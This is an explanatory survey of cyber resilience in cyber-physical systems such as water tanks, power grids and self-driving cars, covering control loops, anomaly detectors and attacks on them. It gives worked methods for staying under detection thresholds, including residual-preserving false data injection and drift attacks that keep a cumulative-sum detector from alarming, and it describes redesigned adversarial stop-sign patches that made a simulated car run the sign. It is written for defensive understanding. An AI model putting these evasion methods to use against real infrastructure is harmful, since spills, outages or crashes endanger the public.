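# Cyber resilience of cyber-physical systems with machine-learning components: how they fail and how the failures are found

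## What a cyber-physical system is and what cyber resilience means

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and steer in a feedback loop. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, insulin pumps, water works and power grids. According to CyBOK's *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2021), part of a reference guide to the security field, the term emerged just over a decade earlier as a common name for problems that aviation, energy, health care and other industries shared once they put networked computers in charge of equipment. Industrial plants used to keep their control machinery apart from ordinary computer networks. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators have since connected the two to cut costs and gain flexibility, which gave attackers new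 ways in.

Cyber resilience is the ability of a cyber-physical system to keep its essential functions safe during an attack or disruption and to recover afterwards. The practical requirements depend on how the system's control loop works.

### The control loop in a water tank

In this example, a tank should hold its water at a level of 800 millimetres. A motorised valve lets water in and a pump draws it out, similar to the treatment-plant example in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020). Control engineers call the physical process the plant, so here the plant is only the tank and its water, not a whole treatment plant. A sensor measures the water level. The valve and the pump are the actuators, the parts that act on the plant. The controller is a program that compares the measured level with the target and sends the next commands to the actuators.

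The controller rarely works from the raw reading, because sensors are noisy and some quantities have no sensor. An estimator combines the latest reading with a model of the plant to produce a state estimate, which is a best guess at what the plant is doing. An anomaly detector monitors the measurements and raises an alarm when they depart from expected behaviour. A human operator sets the target level, watches the alarms and can take over by hand. The system is a closed loop because each action changes what the sensor measures next.

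Two equations describe nearly every system of this kind:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

Here t counts time steps of, say, one minute. The state x(t) is the set of numbers that describe the plant at step t, such as the true water level in the tank or the position, speed and heading of a car. The control input u(t) is the set of commands sent to the actuators. The function f gives the dynamics, the rule that turns the present state and command into the next state. The disturbance w(t) is the effect of anything f leaves out, such as a leak. In the second line, y(t) is the measurement, h is the rule by which the sensor turns a state into a reading, and v(t) is measurement noise.

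For the tank, f is bookkeeping. The level changes by inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area. Suppose the floor measures 2 square metres, the open valve admits 2.4 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 1.2. Each minute the valve then adds 20 millimetres and the pump takes away 10:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 20·u₁(t) − 10·u₂(t) + w(t)

Here u₁ is 1 when the valve is open and u₂ is 1 when the pump runs; otherwise each is 0. Models this crude can fit real equipment well. Using recordings from the water-treatment testbed SWaT, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that reducing a fitted model of a tank's water level to the tank's own inflow and outflow lowered R², the share of variation the model explains, by at most 0.005.

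The residual is the difference between a measurement and the value the model predicts for it:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Before each new reading arrives, the model computes the prediction ŷ(t) from earlier measurements and commands. If the estimated level was 800 millimetres and both valve and pump were on, the model predicts 810. A reading of 803 leaves a residual of −7, which the estimator uses to correct the prediction. A Kalman filter, the standard design, does this by adding a fraction of the residual, and the fraction is smaller when the sensor is noisier. With a fraction of 0.3, the new estimate is 807.9 millimetres.

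The anomaly detector uses the same residual to decide when to raise an alarm. In the widely studied chi-squared version, which *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses as its example, the detector squares the residual, divides it by its usual variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a residual of −7 millimetres scores 49/4, or about 12, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 9. An attack that changes the plant's behaviour while staying under the threshold is called a stealthy attack. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of the problem. According to a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), if someone opens an intake valve and the level doesn't rise, the problem may be in the control, the actuator or the sensor, and either an attack or a faulty device could explain it.

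The residual is easy to confuse with the control error, which is the gap between the target and estimated levels. After a day of heavy use, the tank level may be 100 millimetres below target while the residual is zero, because the model predicted that level.

### Resilience, security and robustness

The standard definition comes from Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, volume 2 of NIST's special publication 800-160. They define cyber resiliency (their spelling) as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" deliberate attacks or hard operating conditions. The definition applies to any system that depends on computing resources. They assume that a skilled attacker will get in and may stay for a long time. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which functions matter most, accept that the system may run in a degraded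 state, and be willing to sacrifice less important parts to contain the damage.

In *Digital Guardians*, a survey of the field, Bagchi, Kim and colleagues (2026) define resilience for cyber-physical systems as maintaining safety and critical functions despite "perturbations", a term that covers attacks, environmental disruption, hardware and software failures, and unintended interactions with people. Because resilience has to cover events outside the designers' fault models, they do not generally expect full restoration and aim instead for "just good enough" recovery that keeps the safety-critical functions available.

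The two texts mostly agree, but they differ on safety. Ross and colleagues treat it as a related discipline and accept that a system may have to be temporarily unsafe if its owners' priorities require it. Bagchi and colleagues include safety in their definition of resilience. Their approach seems better for machinery, because a car can crash within a few unsafe seconds. It still leaves hard cases, though, since stopping a car abruptly on a motorway when its sensor readings conflict does not obviously make it safer.

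Security, in the narrow sense, means keeping attackers out. For the tank, that means passwords, separated networks and checks on who may command the valve. Some official definitions are wider. One that Ross and colleagues quote also covers detection and recovery, so it overlaps with resilience. The narrow sense is still useful because it marks where security ends and resilience engineering has to start. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues explain that security tools alone fall short because some vulnerabilities have no remedy or only an unaffordable one, and because detection algorithms miss some attacks.

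Robustness means tolerating a stated range of disturbance. *On the Definition of Cyber-Physical Resilience in Power Systems* (2015) ties it to "a given set of disturbances" under which the system maintains its function. For example, a tank controller is robust if it holds the level within 20 millimetres for any demand up to 1.5 cubic metres an hour. That guarantee does not cover a demand of 3 cubic metres an hour, and resilience concerns how the system behaves in such cases.

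Definitions of resilience vary. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, apply robustness to unexpected threats and measure it by how much performance a system keeps when one strikes. They define resilience as how far a system recovers in a given time from the same degraded level. They therefore treat withstanding a threat as robustness, whereas NIST's definition includes it in resilience. Their warning holds under either definition: a system with little robustness often fails beyond the point of recovery, so a good recovery plan cannot make up for a fragile design.

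### The performance curve

Engineers usually picture resilience as a curve of performance over time. The curve is level until a disruption, drops to a low point, then recovers, perhaps only partly. Farooq and Zhu (2025), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, describe this curve in discrete time, where Q_t is performance at step t and Q_max is its normal level. The disruption begins at t_f and is detected at t_d, and performance settles at t_r.

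Suppose an attack cuts a water works' supply to 80, 60, 40, 40, 60, 70, 80 and then 90 per cent of normal in successive hours, starting at hour 0, and supply then stays at 90 per cent. The operators notice at hour 2. The measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Value in this invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss, M | largest Q_max − Q_t | 60 percentage points |
| Lasting deficit, D | Q_max − Q at t_r | 10 percentage points |
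| Time to detect | t_d − t_f | 2 hours |
| Time to recover | t_r − t_d | 5 hours |
| Cumulative loss, L | sum of (1 − Q_t/Q_max) from t_f to t_r | 2.8 hours of full supply |

This scheme measures recovery time from detection. If the operators had taken two days to notice the problem and then worked at the same speed, their recovery time would still be 5 hours. Anyone comparing recovery times from two operators needs to know which starting point each used.

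A single total such as L also hides how deep the loss was and how long it lasted. A town would hardly notice 28 hours at 90 per cent supply, yet that gives the same L of 2.8 as the deep cut above. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the area under the curve mixes up the system's resilience with the effectiveness of the attack, so an ineffective attack makes any system look resilient. For much the same reason, *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) treats conclusions from one curve as specific to that event.

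Resilience results also depend on where the stages begin and end, and they are hard to reproduce when analysts mark the stages by hand. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained classifiers on simulated wireless networks to mark the stages automatically. Overall resilience figures computed from the best models' labels were off by less than 1 per cent on average for the networks, and by between 1.65 and 9.56 per cent for a simulated airport not used in training. They also had to merge the "adapt" stage with normal operation, because performance in the two looked the same. So when a curve returns to its old level, it takes a second disruption to find out whether anybody learned anything from the first.

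A supply curve also doesn't measure safety. The works could deliver every litre required while a tank overflows onto electrical equipment. A performance curve therefore needs to be paired with a list of conditions that must hold at every moment, such as "the level never passes 1,000 millimetres".

### Where learning enters the loop

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules or equations written by engineers. It can be used in three places.

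Machine learning can be used in perception, the step from raw sensor data to a state estimate. A level gauge needs no learning, since h is simple. But nobody can write down the h that turns a street scene into a camera's pixels, so developers train a neural network to estimate the positions of cars and pedestrians from the image. Machine learning can also be used in control, where a policy trained on examples or by trial and error replaces the hand-written rule that maps state estimates to commands. In a self-driving car this can include planning, which Bagchi and colleagues describe as working at several timescales, from the whole trip down to fractions of a second, while low-level control acts within a few milliseconds. The third use is attack detection, where the detector's prediction ŷ(t) may come from a model that is fitted to months of logged readings and contains no physical equations.

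In all three places, data are scarcest for the most serious failures. Bagchi and colleagues point out that data from physical systems are expensive to collect and label, limited for failures, and barely available for catastrophes. A tank's logs may cover a million minutes of normal operation and no overflows. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of faults and attacks in these systems, adds that learned components are less stable than traditional controllers and react strongly to shifts in their input data and to deliberate manipulation.

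An attacker can reach a learned component at three points. Bagchi and colleagues list datasets, models and sensors among the places where threats to these systems originate, and the points differ in timing and in the access they require:

- Training data: false or mislabelled records, present before fitting, teach the component a wrong behaviour that it then carries into service.
- The stored model: someone with access to the device or its software updates changes the fitted parameters, so that a component that passed its tests is no longer the one in use.
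- Live inputs: the component stays as its makers built it, and the attacker supplies an adversarial input, one designed to make it give a wrong output.

An attacker who can alter what the sensor detects can attack at the last point without access to the computer. The points also overlap when a component keeps learning in service, because its live inputs later become training data.

### Attackers and novel conditions

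A learned component can fail in the same way without an attack, under novel conditions. A novel condition is a situation poorly represented in the data or assumptions behind the system, such as the first hard frost, a new kind of vehicle on the road, or a pump more worn than any in the logs. Bulusu gives the example of a drone that can become unstable when its payload changes but its control settings stay the same, even though no part has broken and no one has interfered.

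Natural disturbances and attacks differ in how the bad input arises. If one disturbance pattern in a million makes the tank overflow, and patterns occur at random, the operator may never see an overflow. An attacker who can find and produce that pattern will cause one at the first attempt, so average-case test results are little guide to how the system will perform under attack. However, a natural disturbance can affect more sensors at once. A storm can disturb all ten sensors when an attacker may control only one, so redundancy that defeats the attacker may not help in the storm.

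During an event, operators often cannot tell whether an attack or something else caused it. Ross and colleagues note that advanced attackers can make their actions look like human error, structural failure or natural disaster. The first response therefore has to work in either case.

### From a wrong output to an accident

A component-level failure is a wrong output from one part, such as a missed stop sign in one image. A system-level failure is a breach of the whole system's safety or service requirements, such as a collision. Bulusu makes a similar distinction. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs only when errors violate a safety or mission requirement.

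In the tank example, several things can stop the chain before water spills. If the sensor wrongly reports a low level for one minute and the controller opens the valve while the pump is running, the water rises 10 millimetres. The rim is at 1,000 millimetres, 200 above the target, so the mistake would have to last twenty minutes before the tank overflowed. In that time, correct readings may return, the detector may raise an alarm, a fallback (a simpler controller or a safe stop) may take over, or the operator may shut the valve. Bagchi and colleagues, following a systems view of accidents, hold that a wrong control action causes harm only in certain contexts. For example, an open valve is harmless when the tank is half empty. A car that misses a stop sign in one camera frame will usually get many more frames before the junction, though at high speed and in fog it may not.

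The loop can also turn a small error into a large one. If the level reading is slightly too low minute after minute, the valve stays open a little too long each time. A system can also fail when no single part gives a wrong output. In Bulusu's example, a controller is provably stable at the sampling rate its designers assumed, until an overrunning task in the operating system adds more delay than the proof allows. The commands then arrive too late, even though the control law is still correct and the readings may be accurate. Bagchi and colleagues therefore treat resilience as a property of the whole system, including its users. An engineer cannot work out how often the car will crash or the tank overflow from an error rate on separate images or readings alone.

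## How attacks work on a system without learning

An attacker can cause a spill or a blackout even in a system whose engineers wrote every equation by hand. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two decades of research into how much damage such attacks can do and how many sensors or actuators an attacker must compromise. That research gives a baseline for judging learned components, because a weakness also found in systems without learning is not an argument against learning.

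### What the attacker knows, reads and alters

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three things: how well they know the plant, controller and detector; which readings and commands they can see; and which of these they can alter or block. Physical access to the plant, such as being able to open a drain tap, also counts as a means of disruption.

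| Attack | Knowledge needed | Data the attacker reads | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Readings or commands | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the recording itself | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, often along with the plant |
| Bias injection | How the loop and detector settle under a constant offset | None | Some readings or commands |
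| Zero dynamics | An exact model of the plant | None | All commands |
| Covert attack | Everything | All readings and commands | All readings and commands |

Denial of service keeps data from arriving. Operators can easily notice this but may blame a bad network. Many controllers fill the gap by reusing the last value they received. Teixeira and colleagues tested this on a laboratory rig with four linked water tanks, two sensors and a wireless link. When they blocked each sensor message with a probability of 90 per cent, the residual rose but stayed under the alarm threshold, and the water levels hardly changed. The rig was holding constant levels at the time, so old readings were nearly as good as new ones, but they would be less useful to a drone in gusty wind.

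In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and later sends them in place of live ones. On the same rig, the researchers began replaying old data from one sensor, then opened the tap of an upper tank ten seconds later and emptied the tank. They continued the replay until the levels had recovered, and the detector raised no alarm. They didn't need equations to make the recording, but because they controlled only one of the two sensors, they had to know the layout well enough to pick a tank whose emptying would show only on that sensor.

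False data injection is a more general attack in which the attacker adds chosen numbers to readings or commands. In bias injection, the added numbers rise slowly to a constant offset. One such attack on the rig made a tank overflow after about 155 seconds without raising an alarm. A zero-dynamics attack uses false commands whose effects cancel out at every sensor while levels elsewhere move further and further from normal. It emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. The alarm went off only after the tank was empty and a pump had reached its limit, because the plant then no longer behaved as the attacker had assumed.

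A covert attacker falsifies the commands and then removes their effects from the readings. Anand and colleagues note that such an attack is provably undetectable if the attacker knows the system exactly. Much of the literature assumes exact knowledge. This assumption gives a worst case for testing defences, but few real attackers would know that much.

Bulusu classifies disturbances by their origin, the layer where they appear and their effect. This scheme covers both accidents and attacks, and it treats timing as a separate category. A late command may carry the right value, so it is hard to describe in a framework that represents every attack as numbers added to a signal.

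### False data that leave the residual unchanged

The best-known result on false data comes from power grids. A control centre collects readings from many meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the linear model that engineers often use for this:

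z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown state variables and e the meter errors. The matrix H describes how each state variable affects each meter, and it follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The usual estimate is a weighted least-squares fit:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. To find bad data, the control centre computes the residuals z − Hx̂ and takes their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the norm is above a threshold, the readings are inconsistent with one another.

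Now let an attacker add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and choose a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate shifts by exactly c, and the residuals do not change. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold. The false readings are consistent with one another because they are what untampered meters would show if the state were x + c.

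For example, a water tank might have three equally accurate level sensors. The only unknown is the level, and H is a column of three ones, so the estimate is the average of the readings. All values are in metres.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 added to all three | 2.5, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.5 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |
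| 0.5 added to the first only | 2.5, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.17 | 0.33, −0.07, −0.27 | 0.43 |

If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the operators accept a false alarm on 5 per cent of readings, the threshold is about 0.24. The attack on one sensor triggers the alarm, but the attack that shifts the estimate more does not.

In the tank, the attacker has to alter every sensor. A grid is more exposed because each state variable affects only the meters near it. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that an attacker could usually introduce a chosen error into one chosen state variable by altering only 10 meters. That number is low enough to be a concern, since Anand and colleagues use the number of components an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to how likely an attack is.

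The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker needs the current H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators might notice something odd. Their proof shows that the test has a gap, but not that anyone could use it to black out a city.

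The proof also applies only to readings taken at a single moment. A detector that models the plant over time can also check how they change. If all three tank sensors jumped by half a metre within a minute, their readings would agree with one another but violate the flow equation, because no valve on that tank could deliver so much water in that time. The attacker therefore has to spread the shift over many steps to avoid detection.

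### Adding up small residuals

The chi-squared detector tests each residual separately. In the 800-millimetre tank, where residuals normally have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, a detector with a threshold of 9 raises no alarm for a residual smaller than 6 millimetres. Suppose the detector predicts each reading from the previous one, and an attacker who controls the sensor reports 5.9 millimetres less than the prediction every minute. The controller adds water to correct the apparent shortfall. After 34 minutes the true level is 200 millimetres above the reported one, and the tank is full to the rim while the display still reads 800.

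A cumulative-sum detector keeps a running total of the residuals:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − d)

S starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. The detector subtracts the allowance d at every step. Engineers set d above the average size of the residual in normal operation, about 1.6 millimetres here, so that S keeps falling back to zero. With d at 3 and a threshold of 10, successive residuals of 5.9 millimetres raise S by 2.9 a minute and trigger the alarm in the fourth minute.

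But if an attacker holds |r| at exactly d, each step adds d to the total and subtracts d from it, so S(t+1) = S(t) however long the attack lasts. At 3 millimetres a minute, the tank overflows after 67 minutes instead of 34. The attacker could cut about three minutes from this by using up the threshold in one early jump.

The defender can lower d, but below 1.6 ordinary noise would push the total up until it triggered an alarm. Even at 1.6, the tank overflows in about two hours. Anand and colleagues also list a version that adds up positive and negative residuals separately. Noise in opposite directions then partly cancels and the allowance can be smaller, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. None of this depends on where the prediction comes from, so a learned detector has the same problem if the attacker can work out what it will predict. A measurement the attacker can't reach, such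 as one from a separate float switch near the rim, does help.

### Scoring a detector by the damage it lets through

Researchers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches, weighed against its false alarms. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can mislead. On a room-sized water-treatment testbed, the researchers built a detector from a simple linear model of the water's acidity and a cumulative-sum test. It caught every attack they first tried. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and adapts to each. Against a linear model, such an attacker could push the water below pH 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes and pipes, in under three minutes without raising an alarm. Against a more elaborate nonlinear model, this took more than five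 minutes.

By definition, the detector catches none of these attacks, so its detection rate is zero at every setting and cannot be used to compare detectors. Urbina and colleagues instead propose plotting the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause and the expected time between false alarms. They prefer this time to a percentage because a false-alarm percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. At one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces 86 false alarms a day.

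Urbina and colleagues applied the score to a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above its high-water mark. With a detector that judged each residual separately, attackers could spill a lot of water undetected unless operators set the threshold so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative-sum detector prevented the spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. They call that rate tolerable, although it means more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The rate is also a rough estimate, based on only eight hours of normal operation. There is better evidence that the cumulative-sum detector outperforms the other, because it also did better on recorded traffic from a large working water facility and, at all but the tightest thresholds, in simulations of grid frequency.

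The simulations showed that the harm from an attack also depends on the controller, a factor that research on detectors had mostly left out. When the attacker falsified commands to the actuators, a controller that responded only to the present error left the frequency off target indefinitely. A controller that also summed past errors brought it back to 60 hertz, though the temporary deviation could still be large. When the attacker falsified sensor readings, the choice of controller made no difference to the lasting harm, because both controllers relied on those readings.

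The score depends on the defender being able to work out the worst undetected attack, which is feasible for a tank. A covert attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can do unlimited damage, whatever residual test the defender uses.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and the Siemens advisory

Stuxnet is the standard example of replay outside the laboratory. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that its purpose was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from operators. An early version targeted valves at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes how this version recorded the plant's normal values, replayed them during an attack, and blocked operators from changing the valve settings. Later versions changed the centrifuges' speed instead.

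The physical damage Stuxnet caused is less certain than the method it used. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 directly affected at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. But the centrifuges often broke anyway, by some accounts at a rate of ten per cent a year.

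On 23 December 2015, attackers with valid login details remotely opened circuit breakers on Ukraine's grid, according to a US government alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). They did not need to falsify any readings. About 225,000 customers of three distribution companies lost power for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's warning centre, E-ISAC, attributes the outage to the attackers' direct use of the control system. Malware helped them get in and slowed the repair, and a flood of phone calls kept customers from reporting outages to one company.

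A residual test would probably have been little use here, because the breakers operated as commanded. The companies were able to restore power because their staff could still operate the equipment manually.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and machines. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a warning issued in August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, reports that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers were looking for devices that owners had left reachable from the internet or poorly protected. The agencies judge that the attackers were probably gathering information and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. In Teixeira and colleagues' terms, the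 attackers were acquiring the means to read and alter data, and using what they read to learn about the plants.

The agencies list possible consequences but do not report a spill, an outage or damaged equipment. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, points out that the advisory names no culprit, although officials had linked Iranian hackers to other attacks on such controllers that summer. The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but they give no measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for turning a published flaw into a working script. The stealthiest attacks, however, require enough knowledge of a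 particular plant's physics to compute false readings that fit it, and the agencies describe no attempt to do this.

In this case, the attackers are the ones using AI. The controllers they were probing run conventional programs, and a waterworks with no learned component in its control loop faces the same threat.

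## Learned perception under attack

An attacker can interfere with learned perception by changing the scene in front of the sensor, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Many studies show that such changes can make a neural network misread an image, but far fewer test whether the misreading changes how a vehicle drives.

### From an image to a driving decision

Many self-driving systems split the work into stages. An object detector, usually a neural network, takes each camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, sends out pulses of light and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A second network draws boxes around clusters of points that look like cars or people.

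A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, one for each object. It often uses a Kalman filter to predict where each object should appear next. The system uses the tracks to estimate where other road users are going. A planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

Trackers ignore brief errors by design. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule. The tracker starts a track after the detector has found an object in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops the track after the detector has missed the object in a set number of consecutive frames. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, these numbers are 4 and 6. One research tracker drops a track only after 40 missed frames.

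Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) and its camera takes 20 frames a second. The car moves about 0.67 metres between frames and needs about 15 metres to stop. To make the car run the sign, an attacker must ensure that the tracker has no track of the sign when the car is 15 metres away. If the tracker is already tracking the sign and drops objects after six missed frames, the detector must miss the sign in every frame over 4 metres of road. If the limit is 40 frames, the distance is about 27 metres.

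### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that maximises the model's error within a limit on how much the attacker may change. In symbols, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, x is the original image (not the state of a plant), δ is the change, f is the model, and y is the correct answer. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from y. The limit ε often applies to each pixel separately. A typical limit is 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a change that a person would hardly notice.

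Small changes to an image can have a large effect because it has so many pixels. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by less than 0.02. Over small changes, a neural network behaves enough like a weighted sum for similar reasoning to apply.

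An attacker who has the model's parameters can work on this problem directly, which is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and usually designs the change on a substitute model, hoping that it will also fool the target. Car makers do not publish their models, so attacks on commercial cars are normally black-box.

A sticker on a sign also has to survive the approach. A sign 40 metres away appears one-eighth as wide in the image as the same sign at 5 metres. The viewing angle changes as the car gets closer, the light changes through the day, and a printer does not reproduce every colour exactly. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe the standard answer, which is to optimise over many viewing conditions at once:

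maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over viewing conditions t

Each t is one combination of distance, angle and brightness, and δ is confined to the area of the patch. The average can be high even if the patch fails at the few distances where the car decides whether to brake.

### Spoofed signals and sensor fusion

Spoofing means feeding a sensor a counterfeit signal. In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker sends laser pulses that the scanner mistakes for reflections, so that a ghost car appears or a real one disappears. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and found that the attacker can add only a limited number of points to the scan, within a narrow range of angles, and that newer scanners reject many false pulses. A planner brakes hard mainly for close objects, but ghost objects closer than 5 metres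 remain difficult to create on modern equipment.

Later stages can make up for this weakness. If a ghost car further away appears to be moving into the vehicle's path, the prediction stage may forecast a collision from that motion, and the planner may brake. Zhang and colleagues consider this more feasible than placing a ghost directly in front of the vehicle. However, the false object must last for many frames.

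A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its location from the timing of faint radio signals. An attacker who broadcasts counterfeit signals can make the receiver report the wrong place, and a vehicle that relies mainly on that receiver may take a wrong turn or leave the road. As with the water tank, a slow drift in the reported position is harder to notice than a sudden jump. Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they usually combine satellite positions with other sensors and a detailed map.

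Combining sensors in this way, called fusion, helps against misreadings only to the extent that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians. If the errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.25 per cent of the time, but if the same pedestrians cause both sensors to fail, the figure stays at 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues list ways for an attacker to create such shared errors, including using physical objects that both camera and LiDAR fail to detect. False satellite signals can also distort LiDAR data, because some systems use the resulting position estimate to correct the laser scan for the vehicle's movement.

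The fusion rule also determines what an attacker can do by fooling only one sensor. The attacker can create a ghost object if the system accepts any object that either sensor reports, or hide a pedestrian if it requires both sensors to agree.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how much an independent sensor helps prevent accidents. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with more than 10,000 users, in a simulator and falsified its estimate of the distance to the car ahead. Every run without a safety mechanism ended in an accident. Automatic emergency braking prevented all of these accidents when it had its own sensor, but only 19 per cent when it used the falsified distance.

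Chen and colleagues inserted errors of the size that earlier patch attacks had produced, so these runs show what happens after an attack has succeeded, not how often a real patch would work. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs with no attack, ten of them in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Until 2023, studies of patches that hide road signs mostly reported the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether those misses made a car break the law. They applied three published methods for hiding stop signs to four detectors. They rebuilt two from the papers and used sign images from the inventors of the third. One rebuilt attack succeeded in 61.0 per cent of frames, close to the 63.5 per cent in the original paper.

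The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them along the path a car would follow, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car had a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and OpenPilot's speed controller. It made ten runs at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

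The attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, about 45 per cent on average. None made the car run a stop sign at any of the three speeds.

The detection rates at each distance explain this result. In one case, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles an hour had to brake. If frames fail independently, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is about one in a million.

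The attack that scored 71 per cent was also weaker than it looked. Beyond 20 metres, the detector it targeted never found even the unaltered sign, and those distances account for more than three-quarters of the attack's apparent success. At the distances that could affect the outcome, the attack succeeded in 33 per cent of frames.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then added a model of the whole system to the attack design. The redesigned attacks focused on the stretch between the point where the detector first detects a sign and the point where braking is too late. They also accounted for how often a sign appears at each size in the camera image during a real approach. The table shows the cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. RP₂ and FTE are two of the attack methods, and YOLO is a family of object detectors.

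| Attack and detector | Success per frame at decisive distances, original | Same, redesigned | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 33% | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 40–100%, depending on speed |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 27% | 57% | 0% | 10–100%, depending on speed |

On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The lowest figure, 10 per cent at 25 miles an hour, required a further adjustment to the attack.

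The zero results for the original attacks depend partly on the set-up. When the researchers varied the tracker and braking settings at 35 miles an hour, one original attack caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average, and in half the runs at one setting. They also tested a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. In simulation, the original version, designed without any model of the car, led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82 per cent.

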